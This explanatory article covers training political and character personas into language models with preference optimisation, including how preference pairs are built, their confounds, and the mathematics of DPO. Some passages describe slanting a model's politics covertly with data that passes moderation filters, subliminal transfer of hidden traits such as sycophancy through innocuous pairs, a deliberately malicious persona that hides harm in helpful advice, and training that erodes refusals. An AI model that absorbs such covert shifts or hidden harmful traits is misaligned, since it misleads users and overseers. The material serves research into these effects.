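# Training Distinct Personas into One Language Model with Preference Optimisation, and the Side Effects

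## What it means to train a persona into a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its persona is the views, values and manner it shows consistently across many prompts. Developers can change that persona by training the model further, so that it answers in line with a political party or ideology, or as an invented character. They can make several personas that contradict each other from the same starting model.

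Training a persona into a language model is meant to make the model answer as that persona would. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, whether the state should do more to promote equal educational opportunities. They asked once for each of the four parties in the Swiss government, instructing ChatGPT to answer as a member of that party. All four times, it agreed in nearly the same words and recommended tuition vouchers for pupils from low-income families. That answer suits the centre-left SP but is a poor match for the right-wing SVP. The team then trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on about 100,000 comments that parliamentary candidates had written for a Swiss voting advice service. Given the same instruction, the trained model answered for the SP that "Equal opportunities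 are the foundation of our state" and for the SVP that "Promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution."

This contrast does not isolate the effect of training, because ChatGPT and Llama 3 are different models. But before training, Llama 3's answers for different parties were also strikingly alike. After training, the overlap in wording between parties fell to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half of ChatGPT 3.5's figure. Answers can differ in wording and still be wrong, so an annotator with a political science degree also compared answers, and preferred the trained model's about 60% of the time. One trained model answers for all the parties, and the prompt always names the party it should answer for.

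A persona includes a manner of speaking as well as views. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants to be sarcastic, poetic, loving and so on, then asked them where to buy steroids. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B replied "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version guessed that the user wanted to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. All of them refused, so the training had changed their manner but not their decision. Training can also change manner and opinion together. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) trained one copy of Mistral-7B on left-leaning Reddit posts and another on posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience. Asked about public education, the left-leaning copy called it a fundamental right and the right-leaning copy called it "a joke". That bluntness probably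 came from the posts.

### The stages of training, and two meanings of "base model"

Developers build a modern assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant. Pretraining takes most of the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The family's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days to pretrain, most of them spent on a first phase of 5.5 trillion text fragments, and about nine days for everything afterwards.

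Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect example answers and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. SFT has no way to mark an answer as wrong. Preference optimisation does this with preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. In one of the right-leaning pairs of Agiza and colleagues, the prompt asks for an analysis of President Biden's policies, the chosen answer describes their consequences as devastating, and the rejected answer describes them as positive.

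Persona studies often use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Older methods first train a separate reward model to score answers. DPO does not need one and instead compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, typically the same model before fine-tuning (*Psychological Steering in LLMs*, 2025). A setting called beta controls how far the model can move from the reference, with lower values allowing more movement. Agiza and colleagues and Maiya and colleagues both set it at 0.1. The Swiss team tried DPO but dropped it after a first look at the output. They used ORPO instead, a related method that adds a contrast between chosen and rejected answers to ordinary SFT and has no reference model.

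The amount of training data shrinks from stage to stage. For one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million SFT examples and then about 200,000 preference pairs. Reinforcement learning follows, which rewards the model for its answers, for instance when a program confirms that they are correct. The order of the stages varies between developers. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one branch of Olmo 3 skipped SFT.

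Persona research uses "base model" in two senses. Ettinger and colleagues use it for the pretrained model. Many persona papers use it for whatever model their own training started from, usually a finished assistant. For example, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) takes "Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as our base model", where "Instruct" marks a model that already follows instructions. "Starting model" is a safer term because it covers both cases.

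Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, training a political party persona into an assistant means working against a character that is already there. That character often has a political leaning; in the role-play tests of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight ordinary assistants leaned significantly left.

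A model's existing political lean may affect what training achieves. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Democrat and Republican personas from the same four assistants, with equal numbers of preference pairs. The Democrat personas' match with their group improved by about six percentage points more than the Republican personas'. An existing left lean in the assistants would explain the difference, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

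One way to remove the problem is to start from a base model. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes base models that first received SFT on 19,748 examples, filtered to remove everything relevant to the values under study. DPO then trained single values into the models, using 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values. This design requires an extra stage of training, which may be why most persona studies begin with a ready-made assistant.

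### Three ways to produce a persona

The easiest way to give a model a persona is with a prompt. A line such as "You are a sarcastic storyteller", the example in *PILOT* (2025), changes the model's tone and perspective without changing its weights. In a new conversation without that line, the model answers as the original assistant. But some of the assistant's habits remain even while the prompt is in use. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used prompts to simulate individual members of that parliament, and the predicted votes still leaned centre-left.

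Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for inputs that bring out opposite behaviours, take the difference as a "steering vector", and add that vector at a chosen layer while the model writes. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) added it at the fifteenth layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Once the addition stops, the model computes as it did before. However, any answers it has already written in persona stay in the conversation, and the model continues to read them. The same happens when someone deletes a persona prompt halfway through a conversation.

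Training a persona into a model changes its weights, so the persona appears even with an empty prompt and cannot be removed by deleting an instruction. Restoring the starting model requires a copy of the old weights or a weight change that can be detached.

LoRA adapters provide the detachable kind. The developer leaves a large table of weights fixed and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. Agiza and colleagues used adapters of rank 16, which means the thin tables are 16 numbers wide. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of that rank has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Unloading the adapter restores the starting model exactly. A program can also keep the main weights in memory and load a different adapter for each persona, which weakens the objection in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) that fine-tuning is impractical for applications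 that must switch personas on the fly. Each new persona still needs its own data and training run.

Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with two kinds of weight training. They sorted American respondents to Pew opinion surveys into 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income and marital status. For each group, they trained one adapter with SFT and another with DPO on the same pairs, and tested both without a persona prompt. The figures below cover questions on which the groups' most common answers differ.

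| Method | Model's answer matches its own group | Model's answer matches another group |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

SFT raised a persona's agreement with its own group and also slightly raised its agreement with the other groups. DPO widened the gap between the two, but a DPO persona still chose its own group's most common answer to these questions less than half the time. The prompting row is a weak test of prompts in general, because the prompt described the *user* as, say, a Democrat and never asked the model to speak as one. Zhao and colleagues treat that result as a floor.

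Retrieval is often used alongside a persona and is easy to confuse with one. A retrieval system splits documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and adds them to the prompt when the model answers. Many papers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a party persona that relies on retrieval for the manifesto's housing promises knows them only while those passages are in the prompt.

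### Who trains personas, and why

Some researchers train personas to simulate politics. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) used SFT and DPO to train personas of Flemish parties and had them negotiate a coalition. They argue that assistants are too neutral and agreeable to stay partisan for long. *ParliaBench* (2025) tests models fine-tuned to write speeches for the parties in the UK parliament.

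Others want a model to represent views that the default assistant makes sound alike. Stammbach and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise two sets of answers on education for the four Swiss parties, one generated by ChatGPT and the other by the trained model. The summary of ChatGPT's answers described a "broad consensus" that the state should do more, which would have misled voters about Swiss politics. The summary of the trained model's answers described a dispute, with some parties wanting to leave schools to the cantons and others satisfied with the current system.

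Companies shape their assistants' personalities because personality is part of the product. Maiya and colleagues describe "character training" as a standard step at the leading laboratories, which use it to make assistants more engaging and to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. OpenAI has offered ChatGPT users a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy". The companies do not publish their full methods, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version. They apply DPO and then SFT to three assistant models, producing 11 personas from each. One of the 11 is deliberately malicious and hides harm in helpful-sounding advice.

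A last group of researchers trains slanted models to find out how easy it is. Agiza and colleagues needed one graphics processor and between 2,300 and 2,800 preference pairs per ideology. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used less data. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 with 200 economics questions, answered in dry academic prose from a right- or left-leaning standpoint. The data passed OpenAI's moderation screening but still shifted the models' politics. Graham and colleagues warn that a business could slant its own model without noticing, and that someone with bad intentions could do it on purpose with data that no filter would stop.

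### Does it take, does it hold, and what else changes?

Researchers often test whether a model has adopted a persona by using an LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies another model's answers. Agiza and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate answers on a political scale from 0 (left) to 20 (right). Such scores are noisy. When Zhao and colleagues had a judge score the same 600 answers for sycophancy five times, the scores for individual answers typically varied by about half a point on a five-point scale, while the averages for whole groups of answers were much steadier. A difference between two personas over hundreds of answers is therefore more reliable than a striking score on one answer.

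A model that has learned a persona may still lose it during a conversation. Zhao and colleagues built their training pairs from single questions with single replies, whereas real users argue, change the subject and ask the model to drop the persona. Movement away from a persona during a conversation is usually called persona drift. Researchers also use the term for changes in a model's general character over the course of training, a separate problem that can occur without any drift within conversations.

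Side effects are the hardest of the three to check because nobody knows in advance where to look. The models that Graham and colleagues trained on economics alone also shifted on criminal justice and the environment. Their scores on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a developer who checked only that the model still worked would have missed these shifts.

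## How the preference pairs are built

In preference optimisation, a model learns whatever consistently separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. The developer may intend the answers to differ only in political view, but if the chosen ones also happen to be shorter, ruder or better informed, the model can learn those differences as well.

Of four persona studies, two started from political texts to make their preference pairs, one from a written description of a character, and one from existing pairs. All four trained with DPO, and two combined it with SFT.

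### Pairs from political texts

Agiza and colleagues began with social media posts. Llama3-70B, a larger version of Meta's open model, graded each post from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the post had no political content, a 1 meant it expressed the opposite ideology, and a 2 or 3 meant it expressed the intended one. This produced 9,000 right-leaning posts from Truth Social and 11,000 left-leaning posts from Reddit.

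For each post, the same model then wrote an instruction that the post could have answered. Agiza and colleagues trained some models with SFT on these instructions, using the posts themselves as the example answers. The results were poor. Given the statement that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, one model replied "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." The reply was written in the style of a hasty post, and its reason contradicted its answer.

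Llama3-70B wrote new answers for the preference pairs, using the post only as a starting point. The positive answer followed the target party's views and the negative answer followed the other party's. The instructions for the negative answer asked for a similar length and similar points of argument. The appendix that prints these instructions seems to contain a mistake, because the prompt for the right-leaning positive answers tells the model to support the Democratic party and the left-leaning prompt is blank. This is probably a copying error, since the sample pairs do have conservative chosen answers. The published data are therefore a more reliable guide for anyone repeating the work.

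Van Mulders and colleagues took the positions of particular Flemish parties from the parties' 2019 election manifestos. They first split each manifesto into single-topic chunks. They used simple rules to cut the text wherever a new numbered section or heading began. At less obvious transitions, they used Google's open model Gemma 3 to check whether the next block was still on the same topic.

Gemma then read each chunk, listed every distinct policy promise in it, and wrote at least one Dutch example with three parts:

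- The prompt is a question that a citizen might ask and that leads to the promise.
- The chosen answer restates the promise in the first person, so that the model speaks as the party ("we will") and not about it ("the party proposes").
- The rejected answer is well written but either argues from an opposing ideology or avoids taking a position.

Each chosen answer in the manifesto pairs can be traced to a passage in a manifesto. The social media pairs have no such link, because Llama3-70B generated their chosen answers by imitating a Republican or Democrat. But in the manifesto pairs, Gemma based the chosen answer on a real promise and generated the rejected one without a source, so the chosen answers may be more specific. A model trained on these pairs could learn to sound specific even when it has no promise to cite.

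### Pairs from a character description and from existing data

Maiya and colleagues wrote a "constitution" for each of their characters, a list of about ten first-person statements. The one for the humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". For each statement, they wrote five user prompts by hand and had a model generate 45 more, which gave each character about 500 prompts suited to it. They added general prompts from the existing LIMA dataset.

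A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers as the teacher. It received the constitution in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, and had to express the traits without mentioning them. GLM reasons in writing before it answers, so Maiya and colleagues also wrote the opening words of that reasoning, which committed it to staying in character. They then removed the constitution and the reasoning, leaving only the user's prompt and the answer. The student, the model to be trained, wrote the rejected answer to the same prompt without any instructions.

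This method uses the model's default answer as the rejected one, so nobody has to invent an opposite for "poetic" or "nonchalant". However, the student learns everything the teacher does differently while in character. For the malicious character, many of the chosen answers to ordinary LIMA questions were subtly wrong, so the pairs trained the student to be inaccurate as well as malicious.

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) takes all its answers from four public preference datasets, in which people or a model had already marked one answer in each pair as better. A Mistral model listed the values that each answer expressed, where a "value" means a trait visible in the text, such as empathy or honesty. For each of 15 values, the team kept the pairs in which exactly one answer showed it. If that answer had been marked as worse, they swapped the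 labels so that it became the preferred one. The smallest set, for violence, has 637 pairs and the largest, for empathy, has 66,509.

In 35,352 of the empathy pairs, the original raters preferred the answer without empathy, so swapping these pairs rewards an answer that they thought worse overall. In 13 of the 15 sets, swapped pairs make up between 48% and 55% of the total, so differences in general quality should roughly cancel out. The share is higher for deception, at 62%, and violence, at 64%. More often than not, these two sets reward the answer that raters thought worse, so a model trained on them may learn to write lower-quality answers as well as more deceptive or violent ones.

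Arora and colleagues had three annotators check each of 100 chosen answers per value. On average, at least one annotator saw the target value in about 77% of the answers, with a range from 99% for violence to 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that assistants show empathy so routinely that annotators notice it only when an answer is unusually empathetic. That is plausible, but it raises another problem, because many rejected answers would then probably contain empathy too. The check covered only chosen answers, so it did not measure how often the rejected ones lacked the target value.

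### What the rejected answer changes

The same chosen answer can train different behaviours depending on the rejected answer it is paired with. Suppose the chosen answer for a political party's persona promises to build more social housing. If the rejected answer says that the market should provide housing, both answers take a side, and the pair trains the model on which side to take. If the rejected answer says that there are good arguments on both sides, the pair also trains the model to be partisan and to drop its measured tone.

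Van Mulders and colleagues wanted both effects because their personas had to negotiate with each other. They describe their DPO stage as penalising "encyclopedic neutrality" and rewarding combative rhetoric. They do not report how many rejected answers were opposed and how many were non-committal, and they did not train on the two kinds separately, so it is unclear how much of their personas' partisanship comes from each kind.

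Using neutral answers as the rejected ones also affects left-wing and right-wing personas differently. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters and then asked it eight questions on other topics. Without these statements, ChatGPT's answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. If an assistant like this writes the "neutral" rejected answers, a right-wing persona learns both to move right and to be partisan, while a left-wing persona learns mainly to be partisan, because the rejected answers are already close to its views.

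Rejected answers can also contain good habits that have nothing to do with ideology. One of the right-leaning pairs of Agiza and colleagues asks the model how it ensures that its sources are credible when it researches geopolitical history:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| **How it picks sources** | Primary documents, and research from institutions that "share my values" | Cross-checking several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites |
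| **Sources it names** | Heritage Foundation, Cato Institute, Fox News, Breitbart | New York Times, Washington Post, BBC |

The two answers in this pair differ politically in the sources they name, which teaches the model whom to trust. But they also differ in how to decide whom to trust. The chosen answer picks institutions that share its values, while the rejected one compares sources and looks for a record of fairness. Training on this pair makes cross-checking less likely, although conservatives can cross-check too. One pair among 2,800 will not do much harm, but if many follow the same pattern, the model may become worse at research on subjects unrelated to politics. A cleaner pair would have both answers cross-check their sources and differ only in the outlets they name.

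The earlier pair about President Biden's policies is much closer to that ideal. Both answers open with the same words and follow the same structure. They differ almost only in their verdict, so the model has little else to learn from them.

There is little reason to make the rejected answer stupid as well as opposed to the chosen one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected answers worse helps little once the two differ enough. The rejected answer's content still matters because, according to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the DPO loss gives it an outsized effect. A well-argued rejected answer avoids training the persona merely to be more competent than its opponents.

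### Differences that nobody intended

The label a developer has in mind for a preference pair may explain only a small part of what a model learns from it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested this on mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on four kinds of pairs, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Its score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, improving even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was correct. The gains are small and come from one model, and mathematics is very different from politics. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model has learned the intended persona just because its scores changed.

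A model can also learn to depend on a cue in the prompt. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a cue marking the correct letter. When the cue marked a wrong letter, the model gave that letter the highest score on 62% of test questions with beta at 0.1, and on 81% with beta at 0.05. At 0.1 the model also had a bias towards option A, which makes the 62% harder to interpret.

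The wording of a political question could act as this kind of cue. Agiza and colleagues generated the questions in their right-leaning set from conservative posts, using a model they had told to support the Republican party. A persona trained on these questions might be less conservative when a question does not sound conservative. Testing it on questions from the other set would show whether this happens.

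People tend to prefer longer answers. In the data behind *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of LLM judges, annotators chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Preference pairs built from such ratings can train a model to write longer answers. Arora and colleagues' swapped labels should remove much of this bias, unless expressing the value itself takes more words.

Format is probably a bigger problem than length in Maiya and colleagues' data. They published one example for each of their 11 characters, showing how Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after training. The untrained model, which also supplied the rejected answers, used a numbered list in seven of the 11. After DPO, none of those seven answers had one. The sarcastic model, for example, replaced an eight-point list with four sentences of mockery. Training did not always shorten the answers. When asked for the population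 of the United States, the untrained model answered in one sentence and the poetic model in two paragraphs. Comparing two of these characters therefore also means comparing texts of different length and layout.

A chosen answer from a different model carries that model's style. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied DPO for safety, pairing chosen answers from GPT-4o with rejected answers from the model being trained. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell the two sources apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was learning surface features instead of how to answer safely. When both answers came from the model being trained, the loss fell slowly and the trained models were safer.

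Maiya and colleagues also pair an answer from a stronger teacher with one from the student. They wanted to change the student's manner, so the difference in style is partly intended. But GLM's other habits appear in the teacher's answers too, for all 11 characters. Van Mulders and colleagues avoided this problem because Gemma 3, the model they trained, wrote both answers.

Arora and colleagues say they use existing data partly to avoid copying the values of the model that generates it. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because models also generated many of the answers in existing datasets. UltraFeedback, one of their four sources, draws on 17 models, so no single model's tendencies dominate it.

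Reading through a set of preference pairs is not enough to establish what it will train, because a teacher may pass on traits that a reader can't see. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and student models were then fine-tuned on the paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points, although the effect for owls was not statistically significant. That experiment did not use preference pairs, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect with DPO. It scores ordinary preference pairs by how much a hidden instruction, such as to be sycophantic, increases a teacher's preference for the chosen answer. The highest-scoring pairs look unrelated to the instruction, yet training on them increases the trait, even in a different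 student model.

**The left- and right-leaning sets differ in more than ideology.** The right-leaning set of Agiza and colleagues had 500 more pairs than the left-leaning one. The posts came from platforms with different users and writing styles, and the questions generated from them differed too. If the right-leaning model moved further or became blunter, the cause could be the ideology, the platform, the choice of topics or the extra pairs.

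### A matched set of pairs

None of the four studies used pairs that control for all of these differences, but such a set is not hard to design. It would start from a single list of plainly worded questions, used for every persona. One model, ideally the starting model itself, would write several answers to each question from instructions that differ only in the view and the tone they ask for. The developer could then combine the answers in different ways, shown here for a left-wing persona:

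| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, left-wing | Calm, right-wing | Direction of opinion |
| Calm, left-wing | Calm, non-committal | Willingness to take a side |
| Combative, left-wing | Calm, left-wing | Tone |

Training a separate adapter on each row would show what each contrast contributes. For the contrast in opinion, the right-wing set is the left-wing set with the labels swapped, so both have the same topics, writer and number of pairs. The contrast with a non-committal answer is harder to mirror because "neutral" answers may lean left. People on the left and right would need to confirm that these answers fall between their views.

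The two answers in a pair should also be similar in length and reading level. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) used a rule for comparing the outputs of different personas that would also work here. It compared two texts only if their word counts differed by at most 10% of their mean length and their reading levels were within one school grade. When it compared a "Librarian" model with a "Literary" one, the Librarian model won all 33 matched comparisons under a judge with the Librarian's preferences, but only 3 of 34 under a judge with the Literary model's preferences, so length and reading level are unlikely to explain the result. However, adding the reading-level condition cut the usable comparisons under the Librarian judge from 55 to 33.

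Small differences will remain even then. JudgeSense controls for length by making the longer answer the winner in exactly half of its items, and a developer could do the same with training pairs. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) matches the number of claims in the two answers and, as a further control, trains a comparison model on pairs whose winner is chosen at random. Such a model would be valuable in persona research, because if it became blunter or less careful in the same way as the party personas, the cause would be the training process and not the party.

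Having the starting model write the answers removes the teacher's style, but the answers may be weaker. This matters less for DPO than for SFT. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that models can improve by learning from the difference between two weak answers. Lee and colleagues got similar results from DPO whether the pairs came from two small models or from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, whereas SFT on the small model's answers made their model worse. If the quality of the chosen answers does limit what the model can learn, a persona trained this way may argue less well than one with a stronger teacher, which seems acceptable for a study of side effects.

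Finally, people should read a sample of the pairs to confirm that the target view is present in one answer and absent from the other. They should also recheck quality after any rewriting for length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) warns that longer answers may contain more useful analysis, and that regenerating an answer to meet a word count can change more than its length.

Matching the two answers in a pair works better for political parties than for characters. A left-wing and a right-wing answer can have the same style, but a poetic answer can't match the ordinary assistant's style and still be poetic. For such a character, the developer has to let the style differ but keep everything else the same: the facts, the use of lists, the amount of advice, and whether the model agrees to help at all.

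## How preference optimisation moves the model

A language model writes an answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. For an answer of a few hundred tokens this product is tiny, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability. When an answer's log-probability rises by 1, the model becomes about 2.7 times as likely to write it. Preference optimisation changes the log-probabilities of the two answers in each pair.

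### From a reward to a loss

DPO simplifies an older method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers train a reward model on people's choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to pursue the same goal directly from the preference pairs.

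In the formulas below, x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. The model in training gives the answer a probability of p(y|x), and the reference model gives it q(y|x). The older method maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from q:

KL(p ‖ q) = average of log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

Both averages are taken over answers written by the model being trained. KL is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Beta (β) sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the reference model.

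This compromise has an exact solution. Merging the two averages gives −β times the average of log [p(y|x) / (q(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β))], where exp is the exponential function. Dividing q(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) by a suitable number, Z(x), makes the values for all possible answers add up to 1. The merged average is then itself a KL divergence, apart from a constant. Since KL can't fall below zero, the best model is the one that brings it to zero:

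p(y|x) = q(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted according to its reward. If beta is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up every answer the model could possibly write. DPO avoids this by solving the equation for the reward:

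r(x, y) = β log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how people compare things. It gives the probability that someone prefers the chosen answer y⁺ to the rejected answer y⁻ as σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The result is a margin m and a loss, the number that training lowers:

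m = β × ( log [p(y⁺|x) / q(y⁺|x)] − log [p(y⁻|x) / q(y⁻|x)] )

loss = −log σ(m)

Training averages this loss over all the pairs. Its gradient shows what each pair does to the model:

gradient = −β × σ(−m) × ( ∇ log p(y⁺|x) − ∇ log p(y⁻|x) )

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so each pair pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−m) sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, approaches 1 if the model has moved in the wrong direction, and approaches 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause a model's output to degenerate.

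### One pair, worked through

This example uses a single pair and a beta of 0.1. At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. These starting values are the same for every pair, however likely its chosen answer is. The table compares the start with two possible results of training.

| | Change in chosen answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's log-probability | Margin | Loss |
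|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result A | +2 | −18 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Result B | −5 | −25 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

In result A, the gap between the two answers has grown by 20, and multiplying by beta gives a margin of 2.0. The weight on this pair's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.12, so the pair now has little influence and pairs with smaller margins dominate the training.

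A lower beta postpones that point, which is why it allows more movement away from the reference. At a beta of 0.01, the same changes would give a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598, and the factor σ(−m) would still be 0.45. The gap would have to grow by 200 to reduce the loss to 0.127.

Arora and colleagues measured the effect of beta with their value-trained models, giving each model a system prompt that also asked for the value. Lowering beta from 0.9 to 0.01 raised the share of answers expressing fairness from 39% to 82%, and creativity from 10% to 51%. The lowest beta gave the highest share for 12 of the 15 values. The exceptions were empathy, which peaked at 0.1, and deception and violence, which stayed below 10% at every setting.

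Result B has the same loss as result A, although the chosen answer has become about 150 times less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls by more.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In practice, preference optimisation often lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, some other answers must become more likely. The displacement is benign if these are about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if they mean something quite different.

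Razin and colleagues studied where the probability goes by using single-word answers to prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. After a round of SFT on the chosen words, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt, with one word as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. The figures are the lowest probability that the chosen word reached, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

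| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |

In the first row, the model almost stopped writing the exact string "Yes" but still agreed. In the last row, training a model to choose "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

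This happens because a model scores each word using a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. DPO moves the model's internal state towards the chosen word's list and away from the rejected word's, so whatever the two lists share cancels out. For example, if one of the words is "No" and the other is "Never", their shared negative meaning cancels, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

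The same thing can happen with full answers. Razin and colleagues measure the risk with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, a·b − a·a. Here a is the sum of the model's internal states over the chosen answer, b is the same sum over the rejected answer, and the dot is the inner product, a measure of how closely two vectors align. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. Measures based on shared wording did not identify these pairs.

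Displacement can undo the behaviour a developer is trying to train. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the chosen refusals to answers that complied. Removing the preference pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop.

For personas, some displacement is harmless. When another model wrote the chosen answer, the trained model may never use some of its phrases but can still express the same view in its own words. But the finding is a problem for carefully matched pairs. Two left-wing answers that differ only in tone resemble "No" and "Never", because they take the same position. Lowering the probability of the calm answer could weaken the left-wing view along with the calm tone. A developer can't tell from the loss whether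 this is happening, so they have to record the chosen answers' log-probabilities during training and read what the model writes afterwards.

### Extra terms in the loss

Maiya and colleagues added two terms to DPO when they trained their 11 characters. The first is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, −log p(y⁺|x), multiplied by 0.1. They included it to help the training carry over to new prompts, but it also discourages likelihood displacement. In the worked pair, this term falls by 0.2 in result A and rises by 0.5 in result B, so the two results no longer have the same loss.

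That calculation sums the log-probability over the whole answer. Some programs divide the sum by the number of tokens, which would shrink the difference between A and B from 0.7 to 0.0035 for a 200-token answer. But even a weak term can matter late in training, because it keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer after DPO's own gradient has become small.

The second addition is a per-token KL penalty. DPO's derivation starts from a KL divergence over every answer the model might write, but its loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, so the probabilities of other answers can change without directly affecting it. The penalty compares the trained model with the reference at each position, across all possible next tokens, which limits where displaced probability can go. Maiya and colleagues say they added it for stability but don't report its weight.

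They compared stages of training but not these terms, so it is unclear how much either one contributed. Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term protected refusals less well than removing the problematic pairs did, so a developer who uses the term should still check the pairs.

### A starting model that already leans

The formula for the optimal model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so any bias in the reference model carries over into the persona.

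Suppose a political question has one left-wing and one right-wing answer, and the starting model gives the left-wing one 80% of the time. The odds of that answer are 4 to 1, and the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are 1.39. Training raises the log-odds of the left-wing answer by 2 for a left-wing persona and lowers them by 2 for a right-wing persona.

| | Log-odds of the left answer | Left answer | Right answer |
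|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.39 | 80% | 20% |
| Left-wing persona | 3.39 | 97% | 3% |
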